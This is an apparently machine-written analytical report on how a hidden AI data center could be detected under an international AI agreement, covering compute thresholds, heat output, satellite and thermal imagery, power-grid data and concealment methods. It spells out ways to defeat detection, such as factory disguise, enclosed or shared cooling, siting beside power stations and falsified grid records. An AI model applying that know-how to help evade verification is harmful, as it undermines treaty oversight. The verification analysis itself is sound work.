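# How Well Could a Deliberately Hidden AI Data Center Be Detected?

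## What it takes to hide an AI data center

An AI data center houses large numbers of specialised chips, together with the power supply, network and cooling that let the chips work as one machine. Companies build these facilities to train AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal values through an enormous number of calculations, and to run the models afterwards. Outsiders learn about most of the big ones from owners' announcements, news coverage or local authorities' published permits, but these sources don't help if the owner wants to keep the site secret.

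Hiding a data center would matter most under an international agreement that limits AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of one, led by the United States and China. The draft bans the largest training runs, requires inspectors to be present for medium-sized ones, and requires owners of any sizeable group of AI chips to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors can only monitor chips they know about, so the agreement would fail if a party did not declare a large site. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) treat an unauthorised data center as a separate violation from an unauthorised training run. They want detection to be very likely, and to come before the cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage.

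Rival states have a reason to look for each other's chips even without an agreement in force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to disable any foreign AI project that threatens their survival, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government must locate a project before it can disable it, and data center owners know this too. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an assessment that relatively cheap attacks could put today's leading sites out of action for months. In an example from *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a state risks nuclear escalation by firing missiles at a building where it wrongly believes its opponent is training its best system.

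### Measuring size in H100-equivalents

AI chips are processors built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly and in parallel. A cluster is a set of them on a shared network. Because chips differ a good deal in speed, researchers count them in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which this report rounds to 10^15. For example, 5,000 chips twice as fast as an H100 make 10,000 H100-equivalents.

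The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. Memory matters too, so the draft agreement also covers any cluster with more total memory than 16 H100s. A single H100 draws 700 watts, but the servers, network switches, cooling and power losses around it add a lot, and three published estimates work out to between 1 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts 100,000 H100s at about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and switches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives about 10 MW for 10,000.

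The table uses those figures. Its last three columns show how long a cluster of each size needs to complete a given number of operations, under an assumption explained below.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 7.9 years | about 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
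| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 289 days |

The table's power figures are accurate to perhaps a factor of two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, lists an Amazon site built for the AI company Anthropic at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 GW, or about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Its worldwide estimate, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, works out to about 0.7 kilowatts. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the gain at roughly 40% a year, which halves the power needed for a given amount of computing in about two years. A violator with the latest chips would therefore have a smaller site to hide than the table indicates.

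These facilities are small by industry standards. A hundred H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. The world's largest site in mid-2024 had 100,000, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.1 million.

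### How long a violation takes

Training never runs at a chip's peak speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of peak, 10,000 H100-equivalents deliver 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, and one of 10^27 takes just under eight years. Whether a hidden data center of this size is an urgent problem or nearly useless therefore depends on where an agreement sets its limit.

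Published proposals set very different compute thresholds, the amounts of computation or of chips above which an agreement's rules apply. Koopmanschap and Barten collected these thresholds. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training above 10^24 operations. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10^25, while Andrea Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre both chose 10^27. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would need four years to repeat that run. It would need only about two weeks to match the 5 × 10^24 operations used to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a capable model that would be illegal to train under the strictest of these limits.

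Some proposals also cap computing speed, which can be compared directly with the rows of the table. Miotti's cap of 10^19 operations a second is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and Aguirre's 10^20 is about 100,000. Both would require licensing starting at a hundredth of those speeds. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, about half a million dollars' worth of chips in 2025. Sixteen chips running at 40% of peak speed would need five years to reach 10^24 operations. The low threshold makes more sense given the draft's separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training of existing models, which 100 chips in a container could exceed in a month.

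The size of data center that matters is also shrinking. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given ability about threefold each year, so a result that takes 10,000 chips today would take roughly 1,000 in two years. That is why the draft agreement restricts research as well as chips. They also expect distributed training, in which several distant sites work on one model, to become practical for a state willing to accept some loss of efficiency. Their example splits 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW and rank well below the top of any list of suspected sites, which is part of why they argue for tracking the chips themselves.

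### The heat balance

A data center turns nearly all of its electricity into heat. The chips do no lasting mechanical or chemical work, and the light leaving through fibre-optic cables carries away very little energy. A site that draws 100 MW must therefore shed about 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs, no matter what its owner builds around it.

Something has to carry that heat away. A cubic metre of water absorbs about 42 million joules when it warms by 10 °C, so a 100 MW site needs about 2.4 cubic metres of water a second at that temperature rise, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under 20 minutes. Air absorbs far less heat, about 24,000 joules per cubic metre when it warms by 20 °C, so the same site would need about 4,100 cubic metres of air a second. Moving that air at 5 metres a second takes openings of more than 800 square metres. The flows are proportional to the site's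 power, so a 10 MW site needs 240 litres of water a second and a 1 MW site needs 24.

Concealment changes where a data center releases its heat and at what temperature, but not the total amount. An operator who halves the temperature rise of the cooling air or water must double its flow, which requires a larger outlet. Wasil and colleagues list obvious ways an operator might try to defeat remote sensing, such as building underground or releasing the heat into a large body of water. Detection then depends on the background, since a sensor can pick up a lukewarm outflow in a still lake but not in a fast current.

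### What a searcher has to establish

Finding a hidden data center takes four separate achievements, and it helps to keep them apart because most evidence bears on only one.

The searcher first has to pick out the site from millions of buildings as a place to examine. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts find sites that are not deliberately hidden. They start from company announcements, news, third-party databases and social media, then use satellite images and permits for detail. Nearly all of those leads exist because someone disclosed information about the site. Even with these sources, Epoch AI said in a passage quoted by 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, some sites will be too obscure to find, and many data centers under 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. Every row of the table except the last is below 100 MW.

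The next step is to recognise that the building is a data center and not a warehouse, a factory or a cold store. Disguise works by making this step harder. Programs that classify satellite images are easiest to test on this step, because a researcher can run them on known data centers and other known buildings and count the errors. A high score doesn't show that anyone would have run the program on an image of the hidden data center.

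Then the searcher must show that the data center runs AI chips, which most data centers do not. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity went to non-AI work. Some non-AI data centers are also secret, such as those that run a government's classified networks, and a state may refuse entry to them in good faith.

Finally, the searcher has to convince others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider satellite images and open sources most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Scher and colleagues expect an inspector inside a data center to recognize it immediately by its racks and cooling equipment, but getting inside is harder. Their draft requires a council to approve challenge inspections (visits to suspect sites) by consensus, and the council's only initial members are the United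 States and China. Read on its own, that article would let either country block an inspection of its own sites. A state that plans to act alone doesn't need to convince others, which makes the mistaken strike in *Against racing to AGI* easier to imagine.

The chance that a search succeeds is the product of the chances of success at its four steps. If each step succeeded 80% of the time once the previous steps had succeeded, the whole search would succeed about 41% of the time. The real probabilities are unknown, but a search can fail most of the time even if its method for one step performs very well.

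### Building, equipping, running

A data center leaves different traces while it is being built, equipped and run. Construction requires earthworks, cooling plant and power lines. Scher and colleagues point out that burying the lines takes a long time and is itself visible from orbit. Equipping the site requires deliveries of chips, servers and transformers, and Wasil and colleagues would look for evidence of these in customs records and large payments. Once running, the site gives off heat, draws a steady electrical load and needs staff, partly because many common faults require a technician to fix them in person. Teague and colleagues cite a count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s.

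Concealment methods that work well during construction tend to work less well during operation, and vice versa. Teague and colleagues judge that an underwater site would be very hard to detect in operation but comparatively easy to detect while ships lay its cables. They think a data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building would attract little notice during construction but may be easier to find afterwards.

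The value of the last period to searchers depends on how long training takes. If the limit is 10^24 operations and the hidden site has 10,000 H100-equivalents, searchers have under three days after training starts. A limit of 10^25 gives them a month, and 10^27 gives them years. Scher and colleagues based their timetable on these training times. Authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. Running at full capacity, clusters of those sizes would reach 10^24 operations in 1.2, 12 and 117 days. Under a strict limit, a search that waits for heat and electrical load will often come too late, so searchers would have to find the site while its owner is still building or equipping it.

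An owner who finishes before the agreement takes effect avoids even that, because no one was obliged to report the construction and the chips arrived as ordinary trade. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the core of the problem, since controls on chip production, if they hold, would leave only the existing stock to find. They conclude that searchers can mostly find unhidden facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, though they note that this figure rests on a single open-source analysis. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents under active concealment, meaning deliberate effort to suppress, disguise or relocate these signs. They list as a limitation of their study that what concealment can achieve is under-investigated and highly uncertain. How far can a determined state weaken each of these signs, and at what size is that no longer enough to hide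 a site?

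## Satellite and aerial detection

Most published estimates of what searchers could find rely on satellite images. Satellites are the main example of national technical means (the sensors and interception that a state uses without the other side's cooperation), because a government can photograph any place on Earth from orbit without consent. Commercial images are now sharp enough that researchers outside government have developed a method to recognise data centers in them and applied it to about a hundred sites. The owners weren't hiding these sites, so the results describe what can be seen in images when no one tries to conceal a data center.

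### Recognising an undisguised data center

Analysts at Epoch AI usually start with a report that a site exists and a rough idea of where it is. For example, after reading that some of Amazon's data centers were in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Sometimes they find a site by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

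This works because somebody has already narrowed the search to a county. Madison County covers about 1,900 square kilometres, and China is about 5,000 times as large. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* estimates that commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $15, a single pass over China would cost about $144 million. A government with its own satellites doesn't pay those prices, but people or software still have to examine the images.

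Once Epoch AI's analysts have a candidate site, they look for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators along its side, and an electrical substation nearby. Cooling units look like boxes with fans on top, and generators look like boxes without fans. The Federation of American Scientists recommends images with pixels of 50 centimetres or smaller for this work, and smaller than 30 centimetres for making out the small fans on some cooling units. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. These rules of thumb come mostly from American sites. Chinese operators often put the substation inside a building, and operators in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates may do the same.

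The cooling units also give an estimate of the site's power, because the heat from the chips has to pass through them. Analysts identify the type of unit, count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts those measurements into a cooling capacity. The power of the computing equipment is then

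IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch AI multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

The model's estimate closely matched permit data for one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

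Epoch AI says that actual capacity can be as much as twice or as little as half its model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The version of the method that 404 Media quoted gives fan speed as the reason, since it isn't visible from above. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where the analysts had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it, though they had tuned the model on those same figures. A further analysis suggests that 80% of the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

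Mistaking one type of cooling for another causes larger errors. When the analysts applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which shed far less heat for the same fan area.

Images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from an official ceremony in October 2023 to August 2026, when it held an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and drew 170 MW for computing. The analysts counted a building as operational once it was structurally complete and the fans on its cooling towers had coloured fringes in the images. A satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so moving blades produce these fringes. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapour above one building's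 towers but not above another's. The second building still had a crane over it, and they concluded that it was not yet running at full capacity. Cooling also helps show whether a data center runs AI chips, which is hard to determine. Two zones of the campus have enough cooling for AI work and a third does not.

Experts disagree about how much more satellite images can reveal. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing infrastructure, argued in late 2024 that analysts can't easily extract the number of chips, their type or their power draw from the images. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that chips can't be seen from orbit, but defends using images to check construction progress and make broad estimates of capacity. Horinger supports both positions. Images showed its cooling capacity, but Epoch AI needed company disclosures and data on chip availability to convert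 that into a number of chips. Neither would be available for a secret site.

### How much of the world's AI compute Epoch AI has found

In November 2025, Epoch AI announced that its database covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15% of all those delivered to customers worldwide.

The 15% figure is now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and the organisation's methodology page gives 46% as of December 3, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database has since grown to 96 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten still used 15% in July 2026.

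Coverage rose from 15% to 46% in about a year because Epoch AI searched more widely, so the original figure reflected search effort more than the limits of satellite images. The 46% is not an estimate of the chance of finding a given site, because it also depends on where the analysts look. They choose mostly large sites that, with some exceptions, opened in 2024 or later, and they rarely start without a published lead. The remaining half is presumably mostly small, old or unremarkable sites, and an undeclared facility would be among them.

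### Where the cooling signature fades

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find undisguised sites above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on Data Center Classifier, a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. They report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW that Clymer tested it on and missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

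Those four were the only sites below 10 MW in the sample. The sample has none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size at which recognition fails could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites. If the program found all of 20 such sites, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), but if it found all of 100, the rate could be no higher than about 3%. They also don't give the number of ordinary buildings that the program wrongly flagged, which a searcher scanning a whole country would need to know as much as the miss rate. The test covers only the recognition step of a search.

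Their appendix explains why smaller sites should be harder to recognise. It compares the cooling equipment normally used at sites of each size with a 2018 US government survey of commercial buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Usual cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Arrays of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
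| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space |
| 100 | Two to six small units with outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioning: 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space |

Cooling towers shed heat by evaporating water, and large arrays of them are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, so it combines a small building with cooling equipment normally found on a much larger one. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the owner can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and at 100 the cooling equipment looks like that of an ordinary shop.

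The comparison is weaker for large buildings. A 10,000 H100-equivalent site stands out because its cooling doesn't match its building, but the owner could choose a building ten times as large, and nearly half of buildings that size would have cooling towers. The survey also leaves out factories, many of which have cooling towers, and a factory is the obvious disguise for a hidden data center.

Koopmanschap and Barten may be slightly too pessimistic about detection at 1,000 H100-equivalents. If the 3% of commercial buildings with central chillers hold 19% of the floor space, they are on average about six times as large as the average commercial building. A chiller plant on a very small building is therefore somewhat unusual, but it is a weak clue, probably useful only to a searcher who already suspects the building for another reason.

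### Thermal images

Ordinary satellite photographs record reflected sunlight. Thermal cameras record the infrared light every surface emits, which increases with temperature, so they can detect running equipment and work at night. Clouds block both.

A thermal camera's resolution is the size of the patch of ground that one pixel covers, and its temperature sensitivity is the smallest temperature difference it can distinguish from noise. The two interact because each pixel records an average over everything inside it. Suppose a site's cooling units cover 100 square metres and run 10 °C warmer than the ground around them. In an image with 3.5-metre pixels, the units fill about eight pixels, each nearly 10 °C warmer than its neighbours. In a 100-metre pixel, the size in the US government's free Landsat images, the same units raise the average by 0.1 °C. On a 500-metre grid they raise it by 0.004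 °C, far less than the difference between a wet field and a dry one.

Much of a data center's heat doesn't appear in thermal satellite images, because the cameras use wavelengths that pass through air and so mostly record the surface beneath it. A cooling tower that sheds 10 MW evaporates about four litres of water a second and stays close to air temperature. Its plume may be easier to see in an ordinary photograph on a cold day, as at Horinger.

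The sharpest commercial thermal images come from SatVu, a British company that sells them to investors. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu claims that its 3.5-metre images show when a data center starts up, often days or weeks before any announcement, and which substations and cooling units are under load. The article gives neither a temperature sensitivity nor an error rate. Its example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, whose location was already public and which SatVu (2025) had previously publicised. Each image covers 16 square kilometres, so covering China once would take about 600,000 images. The product is therefore more useful for checking a suspect building than for finding one.

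The evidence for thermal images is strongest for checking whether a known data center is operating. In March 2026, SynMax, another company that sells monitoring data, used a drone to review a 50 MW building on the Vineland campus. The building had a reported start date of October 2025, and with all its rooftop cooling in place, it would have looked finished in an ordinary photograph. SynMax judged from the thermal images that it was not operating.

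Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day while the buildings around them warm up and cool down. A data center may show this pattern because its chips run and need cooling around the clock, and a searcher could look for it without knowing the layout of the site. Scher and Thiergart rate the method as feasible within a year, but the one earlier work they list for it, by Wasil and colleagues, is also a proposal. Cold-storage warehouses and factories that never shut down would presumably produce a similar pattern.

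Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) make a much larger claim in a preprint, *The data heat island effect*. If they are right, data centers would be easy to find from orbit. They used NASA satellite data on land temperatures from 2004 to 2024, on a 500-metre grid, and a database of more than 11,000 data centers, keeping the 8,472 outside dense urban areas. For each site, they compared the temperature around the time it opened with the average of the preceding years. The land was 2.07 °C warmer on average, ranging from 0.3 °C to 9.1 °C. They report a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometres away and some warming out to 10 kilometres.

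The reported warming is very hard to reconcile with the heat that data centers release. Ground that warms by 1 °C radiates about 5 watts more per square metre, so keeping a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometres (64 square kilometres) 1 °C warmer would take at least 300 MW or so, before counting the heat that wind carries off. For 8,472 sites, that comes to about 2,700 GW, roughly three-quarters of the world's average electricity generation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, so most of the sites must be far smaller than 300 MW, and most of the "AI hyperscalers" in the database can't be large AI sites.

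Marinoni and colleagues also compare each place only with its own past, not with similar places without data centers, so they can't separate the chips' heat from the effects of new roofs and roads, other nearby development or ordinary warming. The smallest change they report is a rise, although monthly land temperatures vary enough from year to year that some sites should have appeared cooler by chance. The temperature jump also appears in the month a data center opens, when it is usually partly empty. Their result shouldn't count as evidence that satellites could find a hidden site by the warmth of the land around it.

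### Radar and aircraft

Imaging radar sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. It picks up shapes, metal and changes in the ground, so it is good at spotting new construction in places that are overcast for months. It doesn't measure heat, and a data center's roof returns much the same echo as a warehouse's. Koopmanschap and Barten make no separate estimate for radar. It would probably be most useful for finding out when a building went up and where to point a better camera.

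Aircraft and drones can do more than satellites with the same cameras because they fly closer. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they offer centimetre-scale resolution and oblique views, which show a building's sides as well as its roof. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to identify cooling equipment and determine whether a site is operating. But these images still show only the outside. If a 100 H100-equivalent site has the same air conditioner as the shop next door, closer images of the air conditioner won't distinguish the two.

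The larger problem is access, because a state can close its airspace, and the states best able to build a large hidden data center are also best able to keep foreign aircraft out. Searchers would then need the state's consent or a covert flight. An agreement could require consent in advance, as the Open Skies Treaty did when it let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. But states can withdraw from such agreements, as the United States did from Open Skies in 2020 and Russia did in 2021. The treaty's flights were also announced beforehand, and similar notice would give the owner of a hidden site time to reduce activity.

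### What concealment removes and what it leaves

Published assessments mention several ways to weaken these signs but almost never include tests of them. BlueDot Impact's *Are you secretly training AI?* argues optimistically that an owner might mask any one sign, but a combination would still expose a large training site. It is, by its own description, a theoretical exploration without empirical data. The argument depends on the signs being independent, but some concealment measures weaken several of them at once.

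Disguising a data center as an ordinary factory would take away much of the value of all three of Epoch AI's features at once, because a factory can have cooling towers, a substation and backup generators for its own reasons. Scher and Thiergart think that satellite images may struggle to separate data centers from other industrial buildings even without a disguise, and that cooling is the most likely way to tell them apart. The disguise would not change the site's total heat output or electricity use. A patient observer could also notice that the factory takes in no raw materials and ships no products, but only by watching that factory in particular.

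Some undisguised sites give a rough idea of how well satellite and aerial detection might work. Meta's Prometheus is spread across weatherproof tents, rented halls and Meta's own buildings. To estimate its capacity, Epoch AI needed land-use maps and gas turbine permits as well as images, but a hidden site wouldn't have public permits.

Enclosing the cooling equipment removes the feature that analysts rely on most. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, although each can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips and Amazon wasn't trying to hide them. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings. Epoch AI knew about them from other sources, so it is unknown whether an analyst would have identified one without that information.

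Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as companies pack more power into each building. But a state that cares more about secrecy than about getting the most computing from its floor space could accept a larger, emptier building. An enclosed site still needs air or water to flow through its walls. By the heat balance described earlier, a 10 MW air-cooled site needs at least 80 square metres of openings, which sharp thermal images might show.

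An owner might instead send the heat to a neighbour's cooling plant or into a district network. The data center would then have little cooling equipment of its own, but the neighbour's plant would have more cooling than its official business needs. To spot the excess, an analyst would have to know how much cooling that business should need. None of the assessments by Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and Thiergart, or Wasil and colleagues tests shared cooling.

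Building a data center beside hot industry hides it mainly from thermal cameras. A power station that generates 1 GW at 40% efficiency gives off about 1.5 GW of waste heat. A 10 MW data center next to it adds less than 1%, and a 100 MW one about 7%, while the station's own output can change by more than that within a day. Measuring the area's total heat would therefore not reveal the data center. Individual cooling units remain visible in ordinary photographs. SatVu claims it can distinguish them in thermal images, which would be most useful here, but its published example is a bitcoin mine that stands out from its surroundings. Teague and colleagues examine the equivalent problem at sea, where the water dilutes the heat.

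If a state builds a data center before monitoring starts, searchers can't watch the land clearing and equipment deliveries as they happen, but they can still look for them in archived satellite images. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have photographed most of the world's land every few days for about a decade, and anyone can download the images. Epoch AI uses them to date land clearing and new buildings after the fact, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends the same approach for following construction over months or years. If a state hid a new site in 2025 and inspectors arrived in 2028, they would still have a record of the building going up.

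Most archived satellite imagery is coarse. Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels are 10 metres wide, so a building of 2,000 square metres covers about 20 of them, enough to show that a building appeared but not what it contains. Sharper archive images are much rarer. Epoch AI lists only seven high-resolution images of Horinger, a campus it follows closely, and a random industrial estate would probably have fewer. Converting an existing building leaves little trace in the archive, since there is no land to clear and no new roof. xAI put its first Colossus data center in a former appliance factory in Memphis, so conversion can work even for a very large site, although xAI made no attempt to hide the cooling and power equipment it added outside. An inexpensive test of detection would be to have searchers look for known conversions in the archive without telling them the locations.

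### Beijing Military City

Public speculation about a site in southwest Beijing shows what happens when an analyst has a suspicious place and no clear signature. Beijing Military City is a high-security complex of about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the area of the Pentagon, which the Financial Times reported on. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council who edits the newsletter China-Russia Report, proposed that it might conceal a large AI data center. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, notes that the complex has room to expand, that its official purpose explains heavy security, that there are indications of underground construction, and that a nearby lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work.)

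These points only concern whether a data center could be there. They do little to favour a data center over the official explanation, because a large military headquarters would also have security, space and underground rooms. Webster also compares the complex with a 92-acre campus that Meta is planning in Louisiana. But 92 acres matches the 4 million square feet of floor space Meta announced, and the land around the buildings is many times larger, so Webster is comparing the land area of the complex with the floor area of Meta's buildings.

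Webster calls his work a "preliminary, non-specialist review" and says it found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing. He adds that a state committed to a covert program would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but if finding nothing can't count against the existence of such a program, the image search can't support the argument for one.

An empty result is stronger evidence of absence when the search was more likely to succeed. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% probability that the complex holds a large data center. If the site would be above ground and a careful review would catch it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 0.5%. If the site would be underground and lake-cooled, and a review would catch it only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 4.5%. Nobody has measured either detection rate, and images can't replace the other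 methods needed to detect underground sites.

A more informative review would list the features the analyst looked for and the dates and resolution of the images. It would also estimate the cooling and electrical capacity visible on the surface and compare it with what a headquarters of that size should need. The surplus would be an upper limit on the capacity of any data center cooled by visible equipment. At Horinger, analysts could judge in March 2026 that one building was not yet fully running because they knew which cooling towers served it. Webster's article identifies no such equipment at Beijing Military City, and its illustration of excavators working there was made with ChatGPT.

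## Electricity as evidence

A searcher who can't find a site's cooling equipment can look for the power that produces the heat. That power has to arrive through a cable or come from a generator on the site. The amount of power also gives a rough idea of the site's size. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting a facility's energy use into the number of operations it can perform.

### What a utility sees

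Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computing facility's load as high, continuous and flat, with little difference between day and night. Utilities measure flatness with the load factor, a customer's average power divided by its peak. An office that draws 1 MW for ten hours a day and 0.3 MW for the other 14 has a load factor of 59%. A data center training a model keeps its chips busy day and night for weeks, so its load factor would be far higher.

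The load is less steady over shorter periods. Chips that train one model together compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Billing meters usually record averages over several minutes or longer, so their readings don't show the cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter that reads a data center's power supply at least twice a second. Its method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1% on data centers that were only answering users' requests.

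The power readings came from a computer model, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could also trigger the method. Inspectors would have to put the meter on the power supply of a data center they already know about, so the method could help show what a site does but couldn't find an unknown one.

### Sites with the same load

Many ordinary customers also draw steady power all day. Koopmanschap and Barten compare hidden sites of three sizes with the customers they would resemble.

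| H100-equivalents | Continuous load | Data centers above this load worldwide | Other customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip plants, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between the other two rows | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
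| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Mid-size businesses, of which the United States has millions |

The data center counts come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim. Their range for 10 MW is a 70% confidence interval, which they thought was probably too low because it missed many companies' private data centers and many Chinese sites. The estimate also predates most of the AI building boom. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts American AI data centers at about 5 GW in total and projects that they will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. If each new site drew 100 MW, that growth alone would add 150 to 250 sites.

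Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to AI data centers. They run rows of specialised chips around the clock and need fans or other cooling. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW, and the largest reach 500 MW. Some are becoming AI data centers. ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that the mining companies CleanSpark and MARA are converting their grid connections for this purpose. A legal mine would therefore be good cover for a hidden data center, except in China, which banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021.

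These look-alikes are a smaller obstacle for large sites than the table suggests. Epoch AI's comparison of 30 GW with national grids implies that China generates about 1,200 GW on average, enough for at most 120,000 customers drawing 10 MW or 12,000 drawing 100 MW. The real numbers must be much lower, because homes, shops and small firms use a good part of the supply. A utility could therefore check its largest customers one by one, though at 0.1 MW the list would be far too long. For sites of 10 MW and more, getting access to the list is harder than checking it.

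### Who holds the data

The utility has the best data. Its records show each customer's name, connection capacity and consumption, often hour by hour. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a searcher needs the utility's cooperation to use these records, which a state hiding a data center would refuse or fake. In China, state-owned companies run almost the entire grid, so the government could leave a site out of the records it shows inspectors or describe it as a factory.

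Wasil and colleagues consider obtaining grid data through espionage. Operating records would be harder to falsify than the records a state prepares for foreigners, because engineers need accurate figures to avoid overloading lines and transformers. The state could still mislabel the load. An analyst might see a chemical plant listed as drawing 40 MW and would have to work out whether such a plant would use that much power.

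National totals for electricity generation and consumption are easy to obtain but far too coarse to reveal a 100 MW data center, so a government wouldn't need to falsify them. A data center that size would use about 0.008% of China's average generation. If Chinese demand grows by 5% a year, it rises by another 100 MW every 15 hours. Even in Britain, which generates about 33 GW on average, 100 MW is only 0.3%.

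Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent for using energy data as evidence. Economists compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the government had exaggerated growth. But the economists were looking for a discrepancy across a whole economy, and they had to trust the energy figures, which a state with a secret data center would have reason to alter.

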